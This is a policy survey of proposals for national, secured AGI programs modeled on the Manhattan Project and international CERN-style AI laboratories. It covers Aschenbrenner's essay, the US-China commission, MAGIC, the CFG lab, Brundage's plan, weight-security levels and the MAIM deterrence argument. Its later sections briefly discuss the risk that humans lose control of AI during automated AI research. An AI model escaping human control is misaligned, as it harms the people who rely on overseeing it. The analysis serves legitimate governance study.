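# Manhattan Project or CERN: national secured programs and international projects to build AGI

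## The two historical models and the first proposals for an international laboratory, to early 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Private companies, most of them American, lead the effort to build it. Some people want the United States to turn that effort into a secured national crash program modeled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for this in a widely read 2024 essay. Others want several countries to build AGI together, on the model of CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. A third group wants neither a national race nor a joint laboratory. Much of the disagreement is about whether rival states could share AGI without losing control of it.

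### The Manhattan Project and CERN

The United States Army ran the Manhattan Project from 1942 to 1946. General Leslie Groves of the Army Corps of Engineers commanded it, and the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico. The project cost about $2 billion at the time, most of it for factories that enriched uranium and produced plutonium. About 130,000 people worked on it at its peak. Few knew what they were making, because Groves split the work into compartments and told people only what their own jobs required.

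The Manhattan Project had foreign partners. Britain, which had begun its own bomb program earlier, sent scientists to Los Alamos and other American sites under the Quebec Agreement of 1943. Canada supplied uranium and hosted a joint laboratory in Montreal. The United States kept control throughout, and in 1946 Congress ended most of the cooperation.

The Manhattan Project stayed secret from the public and the enemy, but not from the Soviet Union, a wartime ally. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British mission, and Theodore Hall, a young American at Los Alamos, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviets. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, closely followed the American design.

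CERN grew out of the same physics as the Manhattan Project but had opposite rules. Twelve European states signed its convention in 1953, and it took effect the next year. The convention limits CERN to pure and fundamental research, forbids work for military requirements, and requires it to publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. Member states pay in proportion to their national income. *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025) notes that they commit to at least seven years of funding. CERN also has associate members and observers with lesser rights.

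### Who owns the project, and how closed it is

A breach of secrecy can give away more in AI than it did with the bomb. Developers train and run AI models on large numbers of specialized chips; the chips and computing time are together called compute. Training produces the model weights, the numbers that make up a finished model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model and needs only enough chips to run it. After Fuchs gave Soviet engineers the bomb's design, they still had to spend years building reactors and factories.

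"Manhattan Project" and "CERN" each combine two choices that a government could make separately. The first is whether the project belongs to one state or several, and the second is whether it publishes its work or keeps it secret. For example, a laboratory that belongs to twenty countries can have armed guards and publish nothing.

The main proposals up to early 2025 differ on these questions. In 2017 Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, called in the New York Times for an international mission to make AI a public good. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) described an AI Safety Project for research and a Frontier AI Collaborative for spreading access to AI, among other bodies. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposed a single closed facility with a world monopoly on developing advanced AI. *CERN for AI*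 (Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, 2024), written for the International Center for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank now called the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), set out a design for a European laboratory. Late in 2024, Miles Brundage's *My recent lecture at Berkeley* sketched a collaboration of companies and countries under American leadership.

| | Mostly published | Mostly secured |
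|---|---|---|
| **One state** | None of these proposals | Manhattan Project; Aschenbrenner's national program |
| **Several states** | CERN; Marcus's mission; AI Safety Project (findings published, models protected); lower tier of the CFG laboratory | MAGIC; Frontier AI Collaborative; upper tier of the CFG laboratory; Brundage's collaboration (weights secret, decisions public) |

That cell is empty because people who want a national project usually want a lead over other states, and publishing would give the lead away. More surprisingly, many of the international designs are in a different cell from CERN.

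### From a public good to a safety laboratory

In 2017, Marcus argued in the New York Times that university laboratories were too small to assemble the necessary range of talent and that industrial ones chased short-term results. He envied CERN its thousands of scientists and billions of dollars, and noted that OpenAI had about 50 staff. The mission he proposed would have taught machines to read, a much narrower aim than AGI, and shared the results with the world. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, later applied the CERN comparison to AGI itself.

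By 2023 companies were raising billions for AI, and the case for an international laboratory had shifted toward safety. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* proposed an AI Safety Project on the scale of CERN and ITER, the international fusion experiment in France. Several of the paper's eleven authors worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, and it assumed that private laboratories would continue their work. The project would give leading researchers compute, engineers and access to the companies' models to work on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse. Ho and colleagues expected the US and British governments, AGI companies and civil society groups to start it, with wider membership later. They set no budget but wanted collective funding because safety research, as a public good, tends to be underfunded. The project would publish findings relevant to safety. Member states would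 own its other valuable inventions, or license them cheaply.

Getting companies to give researchers close access to their models is the hard part. Companies have good reason to refuse, because a researcher with that access may be able to copy a model's weights, imitate it from its outputs or work out how to rebuild it. Ho and colleagues suggested limiting membership, restricting information sharing within the project, and using slightly older models for research that needs the weights. They also worried that the project would pull safety researchers away from the companies that build the systems, and proposed dual appointments to partly address this. They left open whether the project would be the best way to do the research.

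So even a laboratory that builds no frontier model of its own would need to restrict some access. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023), a report on the release of model weights, also argued that a CERN-like safety project would need careful membership restrictions and information security.

The Frontier AI Collaborative, a partnership of governments and companies, would go further by buying or developing advanced systems and distributing them to countries that lack them, somewhat as the vaccine alliance Gavi does with vaccines. It could also offer access as a reward to states that accept safety rules. But a system powerful enough to serve as a reward may also be dangerous to distribute, and Ho and colleagues were unsure that a workable balance exists.

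### MAGIC: one laboratory and a ban on the rest

Three months later Hausenloy and colleagues proposed excluding private laboratories from building AGI. They noted that AGI has no agreed definition and quoted OpenAI's, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". They argued that a system may acquire dangerous abilities while it is still in training, so inspecting the finished model would be too late. Someone has to monitor the training and be able to stop it, which they believed would be possible only with a single central facility and a moratorium on everyone else.

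Signatory states would enforce the moratorium through compute. They would order cloud companies to refuse any training run above a threshold, which the paper puts at 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, and restrict exports of advanced chips to countries outside the treaty. Juijn and colleagues estimate that GPT-4, released by OpenAI seven months before the MAGIC paper appeared, took about 10²⁵ operations to train, so the ban would have stopped companies from training another model of that size. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

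A compute threshold also becomes less effective as algorithms improve, because developers can train a more capable model with the same number of operations. Hausenloy and colleagues accept this and would lower the threshold over time, but each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the ban.

The United States and China could champion the treaty, and all other countries could join. Members would support the facility collectively, though the paper gives no figure for its cost. They would share its benefits, beginning with scientific and medical results from narrow systems, but membership would not entitle a country to see the research. A small, vetted staff would do compartmentalized work on hardware with no internet connection. They would be subject to "lifestyle monitoring" and could face prison for leaks. MAGIC would vet its findings before sharing them with outside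 researchers, including those from signatory countries. *Taking control* (2023), a policy paper published the same month, endorsed the plan and also called for clearances, closed-off facilities and an isolated network.

Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, with its 130,000 workers, as evidence that such a large undertaking can keep a secret. The precedent is weaker than they suggest, because the project hid its purpose from the public but lost the bomb design to Soviet intelligence. One of the spies had arrived with a partner country's delegation, and a facility that recruits from the United States, China and many other states would give spies more opportunities to enter this way.

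The paper also sets political feasibility aside. It suggests that national moratoria in the United States and a few other countries might grow into a treaty, but it doesn't explain why the first country to stop should expect the others to follow.

### The CFG's European laboratory

The CFG's design grew out of a 2024 proposal by Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, for a European AI Research Council that would pool resources, "similar to the approach taken with CERN". She left the details open. In *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, Reddel and Pataki complained that earlier proposals had dealt narrowly with the use of AI in science and academia. That is plainly untrue of MAGIC, but it explains why the CFG insisted on a large project.

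**Purpose.** The laboratory would develop trustworthy general-purpose AI and reduce Europe's dependence on American companies. The CFG reports do not state AGI as the goal, although Petropoulos and colleagues want an institution that could one day work on the world's most advanced systems. Juijn and colleagues advise against trying to beat American companies by using the same method. They propose three to ten research programs on approaches that industry neglects, such as building systems with mathematical guarantees on their behavior and studying what happens inside a model. The laboratory would still train large models, partly to earn income.

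**Cost and sites.** Juijn and colleagues ask for €30–35 billion over three years. Their worked estimate comes to €31.5 billion:

- €13 billion for 200,000 of Nvidia's GB200 "superchips"
- €11.5 billion for the connections between them, buildings, cooling and other infrastructure
- €4.5 billion for 3,000 staff
- €2.5 billion for energy and other operations

The researchers would work in one city, and the chips would sit on one to five campuses with plenty of space and steady, clean power. Chips exchange data constantly during a training run, so scattering them across all the member states would waste much of the money. The EU, the member countries and private partners would provide most of the funds up front, and licenses and the rental of spare compute would bring in more later.

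The proposed budget is large for a public laboratory but small for the industry. In January 2025, Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on infrastructure that year, more than twice what the laboratory would spend in three years. Petropoulos and colleagues reply that DeepSeek, a Chinese company with modest resources, had just shown that the richest developer does not automatically win. This supports the idea that the laboratory could catch up, but it gives less reason to expect it to stay ahead, since its competitors can use low-cost methods too.

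The laboratory's founders would be the countries of the EU and the rest of the European Economic Area, Britain, Switzerland and Canada. Partial members could join later, with access only to the less sensitive work. Neither the United States nor China would be a founder, so the laboratory would add a competitor to the race rather than end it.

A board of national representatives would appoint the executive director and make the largest decisions, such as whether to admit a member or release a powerful model. Votes would depend partly on each country's investment, and major decisions would need a supermajority. The director would run daily business without interference. Two independent expert boards would advise the representatives, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and releasing models. Petropoulos and colleagues prefer to set up the laboratory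 as an EU Joint Undertaking, a type of public-private research body, because an intergovernmental organization like CERN takes years to set up, whereas the supercomputing undertaking EuroHPC was operating ten months after it was proposed.

Juijn and colleagues set the laboratory's security using a scale from the research institute RAND. The scale runs from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop most top-priority operations by the most capable state agencies. Most research would be in an open tier at SL1 or SL2. An upper tier at SL3 or SL4 would hold models that cross internal risk thresholds, some defensive technology and a unit that assesses AI threats. SL4 is meant to stop a capable state's standard operations, so a rival that made the laboratory a priority might still get in. The design allows for SL5 later, as the work becomes more valuable.

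Private laboratories would carry on as before. Companies could co-fund the work after screening, join research programs and build products on the results, but they could only advise on governance. Petropoulos and colleagues would release models in three stages, following *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. The international laboratory would publish the weights of its early models. Once models became too risky to publish, it would license their weights to qualified companies. It would keep the weights of the most dangerous models and give customers only remote access to those models.

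### Brundage's collaboration

Brundage had led policy research at OpenAI and co-wrote *International Institutions for Advanced AI*. By late 2024 he wanted a civilian project that would in time become the leading developer of advanced AI, which was more ambitious than a safety laboratory. He argued that companies at similar levels of capability are under too much competitive pressure to wait for one another, whereas a project with a long lead could slow down whenever safety required it.

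In Brundage's proposal, the partners would first design and build secure chips and data centers, up to SL5. Then they would pool their safety research and agree on a plan for going further. They would combine their compute and technical secrets to build systems well beyond human ability only after that. Finally, they would distribute the benefits. He argues that if they pooled capabilities at the start, thieves would probably take the results. The CFG laboratory would start its most sensitive work at a lower level of security and raise that level as it went.

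He wants the United States to lead, with early roles for its closest intelligence allies and for Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands, which matter to the chip supply. He would like the EU to take part, and thinks the partners cannot postpone the question of China for long. One company could start by committing 1 percent of its compute, a second would match it, the first would go to 3 percent, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk at once. Governments and companies would both contribute, but he gives no budget and leaves the commercial terms open. Companies could still make smaller systems, but whether they could legally compete at the frontier would depend on how far the coalition had progressed.

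Brundage argues that the weights have to stay secret but the project as a whole does not. Weights are a list of numbers, so keeping them secret is the same as protecting them from theft. But outsiders need to see enough of the project to criticize its security, and rivals may read heavy secrecy as an attempt to race ahead. He would therefore have the project publish safety results, hold public discussions of acceptable risk and protect whistleblowers. It would also offer remote access to its strongest models and perhaps publish the weights of weaker ones.

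He also warns that "CERN for AI" can mean very different projects. The phrase leaves open the project's goal, members, legal form, treatment of existing companies and handling of profits, and different choices could lead to very different outcomes. He says the same of a "Manhattan Project for AI". Serious versions of either would probably take similar early steps on security, although the first label suggests global, civilian aims and the second national, military ones.

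Brundage concedes that his plan resembles the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to put atomic energy under international control, and that it might fail in the same way. He sees some hope in the differences. Companies rather than militaries developed AI, and its supply chain has chokepoints, such as the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of a machine that advanced chip production depends on. These chokepoints would help a coalition keep its lead but would do little to reduce the distrust between Washington and Beijing, a problem he admits he has not solved.

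### A laboratory that makes something worth stealing

An obvious objection to the comparison is that CERN studies nature, while an AGI project would build something valuable and dangerous. CERN's members lose nothing when it publishes a measurement of the Higgs boson, because no rival can turn the measurement into a product or a weapon. Members of an AGI project would have reasons to keep what they built from others and from one another. Darryl Wright, in a paper for a 2023 course on AI governance, feared that CERN's example could give people a false sense that they know how to run such an organization.

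The CFG reports accept that the laboratory's output would be valuable. Juijn and colleagues expect it to attract espionage and theft, and they propose security tiers and licensing of results in response. They also see its value as an advantage, because licenses and paid access would bring in revenue. A shareholder system could divide that revenue among the members, on terms that favor small countries while still rewarding large investors. A government that would hesitate to spend billions on pure research might spend them for a share of the revenue.

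This meets the objection about theft better than the one about rivalry. At CERN, no government has to worry that another member will take a valuable technology for itself. Here the members would have to agree on who gets licenses, whose companies benefit and who may enter the upper tier, and these decisions would matter more with each new model. Petropoulos and colleagues recognize part of this problem. Their proposal keeps governments out of decisions on individual research programs, for fear that each would favor its own industry. It also allows members to be expelled for passing on technology without permission, though expulsion would not recover copied weights. The publishing rules also tighten as the models improve, so anything like CERN's duty to publish would cover less of the laboratory's work as it made progress.

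## The case for a national, secured program in 2024

Aschenbrenner published his 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, online in June 2024. Fortune (2025) describes how it suddenly made him known beyond AI safety circles. In November 2024, a commission that advises the US Congress made a "Manhattan Project-like" program its first recommendation. Aschenbrenner mainly predicts such a project, though he describes it in some detail, while the commission asked Congress for one and left most of the design to others.

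### Aschenbrenner's argument

The argument has five steps:

1. AGI could arrive by about 2027, which Aschenbrenner (2024) calls "strikingly plausible". OpenAI's models went from roughly a preschooler's ability to a smart high-schooler's in the four years between GPT-2 and GPT-4. He extends the trends behind that jump, such as the growth of compute, and expects another of similar size.
2. AGI would then automate AI research. A hundred million copies working as researchers could make a decade's progress in a year. They would soon produce superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks.
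3. Superintelligence would give whoever held it a decisive military advantage. A lead of months could settle a war, and by the early 2030s the whole US arsenal would probably be obsolete.
4. American laboratories cannot keep secrets from China. As things stood in 2024, he thought, Chinese spies could take both the weights and the algorithmic secrets, meaning the unpublished methods that laboratories use to build their models.
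5. The US government will therefore take charge, and some form of government AGI project will exist by 2027 or 2028.

Officials would have to believe most of this before they acted, and Aschenbrenner expects them to be late. He recalls March 2020, when the United States went from ignoring Covid to shutting down within weeks and Congress appropriated more than 10 percent of GDP. The atomic bomb project also started slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research, and the full-scale effort did not begin until December 1941. Aschenbrenner thinks minds in Washington could change around 2026 or 2027 after a frightening demonstration, such as an AI that helps a novice make a bioweapon, or after the discovery of Chinese spies in a leading laboratory.

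### The project he predicts

The chapter *The Project* sets out how the government might take over. Aschenbrenner expects the AI laboratories, the large cloud companies and the government to form a joint venture, perhaps through contracts like those the Defense Department has with Boeing and Lockheed Martin. He doesn't rule out the more direct route of nationalization, with researchers on the military payroll. In the joint venture, the laboratories would merge "voluntarily" (the quotation marks are his), and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. He points out that companies would have a much larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished bomb.

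A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location. After extreme vetting, they would work under constant monitoring in a SCIF, a facility the government has approved for handling classified information. They would have less freedom to leave. The government would guard the data centers to keep spies away from the weights and to stop an adversary from sabotaging or attacking the sites.

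Aschenbrenner wants the elected government to command superintelligence, as it commands nuclear weapons. He doesn't trust a company's chief executive or a nonprofit board with that much power. He argues that courts, the constitution and officers who refuse illegal orders have restrained the American government for a long time, while the special governance structures of AI laboratories "collapsed the first time they were tested". Congress knew almost nothing about the Manhattan Project, and to avoid repeating that, he suggests that the Senate confirm the new project's key officials.

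This is only an outline of a chain of command. He doesn't say who would run the project day to day or who could halt a training run that looked dangerous, and he complains that hardly anyone has worked on such questions. He says the government would keep the military uses, and companies would be free to sell civilian ones once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing built the 707 airliner after its bombers.

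### What he forecasts and what he recommends

Aschenbrenner presents his main claim as descriptive, saying that a government project is coming whether or not anyone likes it. He also argues that it should come. Competing companies might race through the automation of AI research without stopping for safety, he argues, and he expects regulation to be too slow when the situation is changing every week. A single project with a clear lead could use some of that lead to work on safety. Although he isn't confident that a government would handle this well, he is confident that startups would do worse.

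He recommends that the government start a couple of years before the crisis, so that it has time to improve security, brief officials and build a working merged laboratory. He also wants proper checks on the project and a coalition of allies.

The forecast is hard to test because many arrangements would satisfy it. Full nationalization would count, and a set of defense contracts with companies that otherwise stayed independent might too. The forecast also gives little support to the recommendations, because the US government might well take over AGI development in a panic and do it badly, as he fears.

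### Allies and China

The plan is more international than its reputation suggests. Aschenbrenner proposes that an inner coalition of democracies, including Britain (the home of Google DeepMind), Japan, South Korea and NATO members, develop superintelligence together. His model is the Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States agreed to develop the atomic bomb together and not to use it against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The allies would bring talent, industry and control of the chip supply chain, and he hopes they would also check American power.

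Aschenbrenner's list of members is close to Brundage's. The two plans differ more in purpose and openness. Brundage wants a civilian project that holds public discussions of risk, while Aschenbrenner wants a defense project in a secure facility. The Quebec Agreement is an awkward precedent to offer an ally, because Congress cut off most of the cooperation within a year of the war's end.

For countries outside the coalition, Aschenbrenner proposes a bargain like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The coalition would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence, including with non-democracies, and promise not to use it offensively against countries that accepted. Those countries would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept limits on uses with military potential. The United States would enforce the arrangement if necessary.

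China could accept these terms only by conceding the race, so Aschenbrenner would offer Beijing a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. His plan would therefore share membership and benefits internationally but leave all control with the United States and its allies.

### The Commission's recommendation

Congress created the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The USCC reports to Congress each year and recommends action, but it cannot pass laws or fund a program. All 12 members approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, which contains 32 recommendations, including ten that the commission singled out as the most important.

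In the first of these, the commissioners ask Congress to create and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" aimed at "racing to and acquiring" AGI. They define AGI as systems at least as good as people in every cognitive domain, and add that these "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". The two parts of this definition set different goals, since a system that merely matched people would meet the first but not the second, which is closer to superintelligence.

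They recommend two specific measures:

- Congress would give the executive branch broad authority, and money, to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies.
- The secretary of defense would give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating. This rating, according to The Decoder, marks programs of "the highest national priority". Suppliers have to fill DX-rated orders before others.

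The recommendation does not mention a secure site, vetting of researchers or protection of model weights. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the idea, told Axios in *US China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the Commission had left the details to the executive branch. He cited the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program as precedents for contracting with industry. Both did contract with industry, but in the Manhattan Project the government owned the factories and the bombs. The Commission did not say who would own an AGI that a company built under contract, or how closed the work would be.

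In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Matt Chessen and Craig Martell (2025) agreed that American leadership in AGI was vital but called the commissioners' model, the Manhattan Project, too narrow. They preferred the Apollo program, which they described as an effort by the whole of society.

### Was China racing to AGI?

On the day the report came out, Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and adviser to the chief executive of the software company Palantir, told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Anna Tong's article, *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI initiative*, cites no evidence for the claim.

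The journalist Garrison Lovely looked for that evidence and published *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* in his newsletter, Obsolete, the same day. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the recommendation itself. He also found basic errors, such as references to a nonexistent "ChatGPT-3" and a description of OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". Lovely objected that the Commission had called for a race without showing that China was competing, though he did not claim to know that China wasn't trying to build AGI. Helberg did not reply to his request for comment.

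The report's chapter *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024) cites a 2017 Chinese government plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and an estimate that the Chinese state had invested more than $150 billion in semiconductors since 2014. It also describes military purchases of AI for drones and surveillance. But it concludes that the United States leads in advanced chips, total compute and AI models, and it quotes the chairman of Alibaba, who put Chinese companies at least two years behind. This is evidence of a broad state effort to catch up in AI, but a government could pursue every part of that effort without aiming at AGI.

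Later evidence also favors Lovely on this point. Chan (2026) told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through the economy, not to achieve AGI. USCC's staff working paper *Two Loops* (2026) describes an advantage that China might gain, even without the best chips, by using open models throughout its factories and collecting the data. Chinese companies may still pursue AGI on their own, so this evidence doesn't settle how quickly someone in China could build it.

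Commissioners defended the recommendation mainly by citing competition with China. Kuiken warned at a hearing that if China reached AGI first, the United States would be at a "perpetual strategic disadvantage" (The Washington Times, 2024). In February 2025, just after DeepSeek released a model much closer to the American ones than many people had expected, he told Axios that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time and should not rely on intelligence agencies to warn them.

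Kuiken's point about surprises is reasonable, and DeepSeek was one. But an argument from what China might be hiding could justify a crash program at almost any time, because a lack of evidence never counts against it. The argument supports taking precautions, but less strongly than Helberg's claim would have.

### What a company cannot secure alone

Aschenbrenner's claim about poor security has better support. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report by the company Gladstone AI, concludes that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading American laboratories. According to The Washington Times (2025), Gladstone based this on interviews with laboratory staff, intelligence officers, hackers and others. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, so the claim that China has penetrated every leading laboratory deserves some caution.

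*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the RAND report in which Nevo, Karpur and colleagues introduced the SL1 to SL5 scale, is the most careful study of the problem. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, counts 38 distinct attack routes in it. The most capable attacker on the scale is a state that puts the equivalent of about 1,000 leading experts and up to $1 billion into a single operation, and can also draw on spies and network access built up over decades.

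A company can do much of the early security work itself. Nevo and colleagues recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hiring outside experts to try to steal them. But *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts most laboratories at only SL2 or SL3. It estimates that reaching SL5 could take five years of research and a huge investment, which a company has little commercial reason to make.

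The state can help with both money and expertise. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) predicts that companies will need advice from intelligence and security agencies at SL4 and SL5. Members of the RAND team later proposed a national sprint to SL5 in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) draws on government specifications for protecting cables that carry secrets and shielding rooms so that nobody outside can pick up the equipment's signals.

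Aschenbrenner thinks security alone requires a government project. The RAND work supports the narrower claim that a private laboratory probably can't keep out a determined major power without the state's help. The state could give that help to companies that remained private, and the Forum post recommends such a partnership. Security is a strong argument for a closed project, but it doesn't determine who should own it.

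If SL5 takes five years, a project started in 2027 under his plan would have to build AGI before it could reliably protect it. In the meantime, a merger would put the most valuable secrets in one place. The project would also protect algorithmic secrets less well than weights, because researchers carry those secrets in their heads.

### What the money would buy

The Manhattan Project cost about 0.4 percent of US GDP in its peak year. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025), written for the research group Epoch AI, converts this to about $122 billion, which implies a GDP of $30.5 trillion. If nominal GDP has since grown by 5 percent, the same share would be about $128 billion in 2026.

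| Spending | Amount | Share of a $30.5 trillion GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Kuiken's estimate for the Commission's program, over several years | $10–30 billion in total | 0.03–0.1% if spent in one year |
| OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas | $32 billion in total | 0.1% |
| Manhattan Project's peak share | $122 billion a year | 0.4% |
| Berg and Ho's projection of spending on AI hardware in the US | $230 billion a year | 0.75% |
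| Apollo program's peak share | $244 billion a year | 0.8% |

Private companies have therefore passed the Manhattan Project's scale without a national program. Berg and Ho's $230 billion is an average for the years to 2027. It looks low for 2026, because Amazon alone told investors early that year to expect about $200 billion of capital spending, much of it for AI. Even the top of the range Kuiken gave at an event in May 2025 is slightly less than the cost of the Abilene site given in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Aschenbrenner's figure is in the trillions, and spending just $1 trillion in one year would take about 3.3 percent of GDP, eight times the Manhattan Project's peak share.

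A government could still speed up AI development by pooling the compute that companies already have. Berg and Ho use two methods to estimate that a national project could complete a training run of 2×10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027. That run would be about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and would come roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

The first estimate starts with Apollo's share of GDP, $244 billion a year for three years, with 80 percent spent on hardware. A dollar spent on Nvidia's H100 chips buys 2.2×10¹⁰ operations per second, and the estimate assumes that this improves by 30 percent a year. Running all the chips for 100 days at 40 percent of full speed, with a less precise number format that doubles the speed, gives 1.2×10²⁹ operations. The Manhattan Project's share of GDP would give half that, or nearly 3,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4.

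The second method extends the trend in Nvidia's sales and assumes that the project gets most of the chips in the country. The project would then have the equivalent of 27 million H100s, enough for about 3×10²⁹ operations.

Running those chips in one place would take 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is feasible, since power companies already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027. The government could use the Defense Production Act to put the project's orders first, much as the Manhattan Project did with its own priority rating.

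The estimate is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Berg and Ho assume ample money and political support from 2025 on, so a later start would push the date back. They acknowledge that a war over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips, and that developers need time for smaller experiments before a run of this size. More compute would also not guarantee AGI. Combining existing resources under one organization would by itself give it four or five times the compute of the largest project, equivalent to about a year of progress. Companies would have to give up control of their chips, which the Commission did not ask them to do.

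### Whether the project is inevitable

Berg and Ho say that a national project is possible but might never happen. Aschenbrenner is certain that it will, partly because he expects a close Chinese rival to alarm Washington. The pseudonymous writer Gwern challenged that expectation in a comment on Lovely's article, relaying the impressions of Steve Hsu, a longtime China hawk who had talked to investors, officials and researchers in China. Hsu found no interest in an AGI race. The people he met expected to let the Americans go first, then copy the results and sell them more cheaply. This is one traveler's account from 2024, but if it is right, the United States could choose not to start a crash program.

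Gwern also asked what the United States would do if it won. China would see that AGI was possible and begin its own crash program, perhaps a year behind. The United States could then sabotage or threaten to bomb Chinese laboratories, license the technology to China, or simply enjoy a year of faster growth. Aschenbrenner's answer is to use the lead to strengthen American defenses and then offer the bargain of shared benefits. But if China refused, the United States would have to enforce the bargain against a nuclear power, and Gwern doubted that it would be willing to.

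## Objections to a national race, from 2025

Gwern asked what the United States would do after winning the race. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) argued that China would not let the United States win. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, at the time. All three want the United States to compete hard with China in AI but reject a crash program to build superintelligence first.

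### Four objections to a Manhattan Project

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a project that would gather chips and top researchers in a desert compound, build superintelligence and gain a "strategic monopoly". Others call this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead so large that its holder could impose its will on all rivals. Hendrycks and colleagues attribute this plan to the US-China commission, but the commission proposed no secure site, and their description fits Aschenbrenner's essay better.

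They argue that rivals would not wait for the United States to build superintelligence. China would have to accept American terms if the United States kept control of it, and would be in danger along with everyone else if the United States lost control. As precedents for preventive attack, they cite Bertrand Russell's proposal to strike the Soviet Union before it grew stronger, and American discussions in the early 1960s about crippling China's nuclear program. But the United States attacked neither country, and both built their bombs. The precedents show that people consider preventive attacks on a rising rival, but that governments can decide against them.

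Satellites would spot the project's large compound, and nothing can currently protect an above-ground data center from hypersonic missiles. Building the data center underground would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. An underground site would also be hard to cool and even harder to expand later with many more chips, and saboteurs would have years to interfere before it opened.

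The staff would be another weakness. Chinese nationals make up at least a tenth of the researchers at most American AI companies, and many of their colleagues would struggle to get a security clearance. Removing all these people would send talent abroad, but keeping them would leave openings for Chinese intelligence, which could, for example, pressure a researcher visiting home. Hendrycks and colleagues consider it implausible to keep secrets from a superpower, and would settle for security that stops terrorists and ideological leakers. Aschenbrenner agrees that security is weak, but concludes that the government should make it extremely strong.

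Finally, a bid for monopoly invites attack whether or not it would have worked. Hendrycks and colleagues diagram the possible outcomes, including one in which the United States wins outright. They call extreme escalation the typical outcome and human extinction the worst. The diagram gives no probabilities, so a supporter of the project could dispute their judgment that escalation is typical.

Superintelligence Strategy includes extinction among the possible outcomes because of what it calls an intelligence recursion, the full automation of AI research that Aschenbrenner also expects. It argues that people who ran this process at full speed with existing safeguards would probably lose control of it, and that a race would make officials accept more risk. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton would accept at most a three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere, but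 leaders afraid of losing an AI race might accept a risk above 10 percent.

Most of this argument applies to any project that seeks a monopoly, whether a government or a company owns it. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves say that companies are already paying for several "AI Manhattan Projects". If China fears American superintelligence, it should also be alarmed by a private laboratory close to building it, though a government program would make the intention to seek a monopoly harder to deny.

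### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues believe these dangers already restrain the major powers. They call the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Each state fears a rival will dominate it with superintelligence or lose control of the technology. Each can also damage its rivals' projects, so any state that seeks sole control should expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt.

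The sabotage would escalate in steps. A state would begin by spying, then covertly interfere with a rival's training runs, and then openly launch cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply. The next steps would be physical strikes, which Hendrycks and colleagues think are probably unnecessary, and then broader hostilities.

To keep this from turning into a war, they recommend that governments:

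- make clear in advance how they would escalate, so that nobody misreads an act of sabotage
- build large data centers far from cities
- agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable
- allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies, so that rivals can leave ordinary commercial services alone
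- keep advanced chips away from terrorists and rogue states

Deterrence is the first part of a three-part strategy. The second, nonproliferation, means tracking chips, protecting model weights from terrorists, and building safeguards into models. The third, competitiveness, includes making AI chips at home instead of relying on Taiwan, securing a supply of drones, and making it easier for foreign AI scientists to immigrate.

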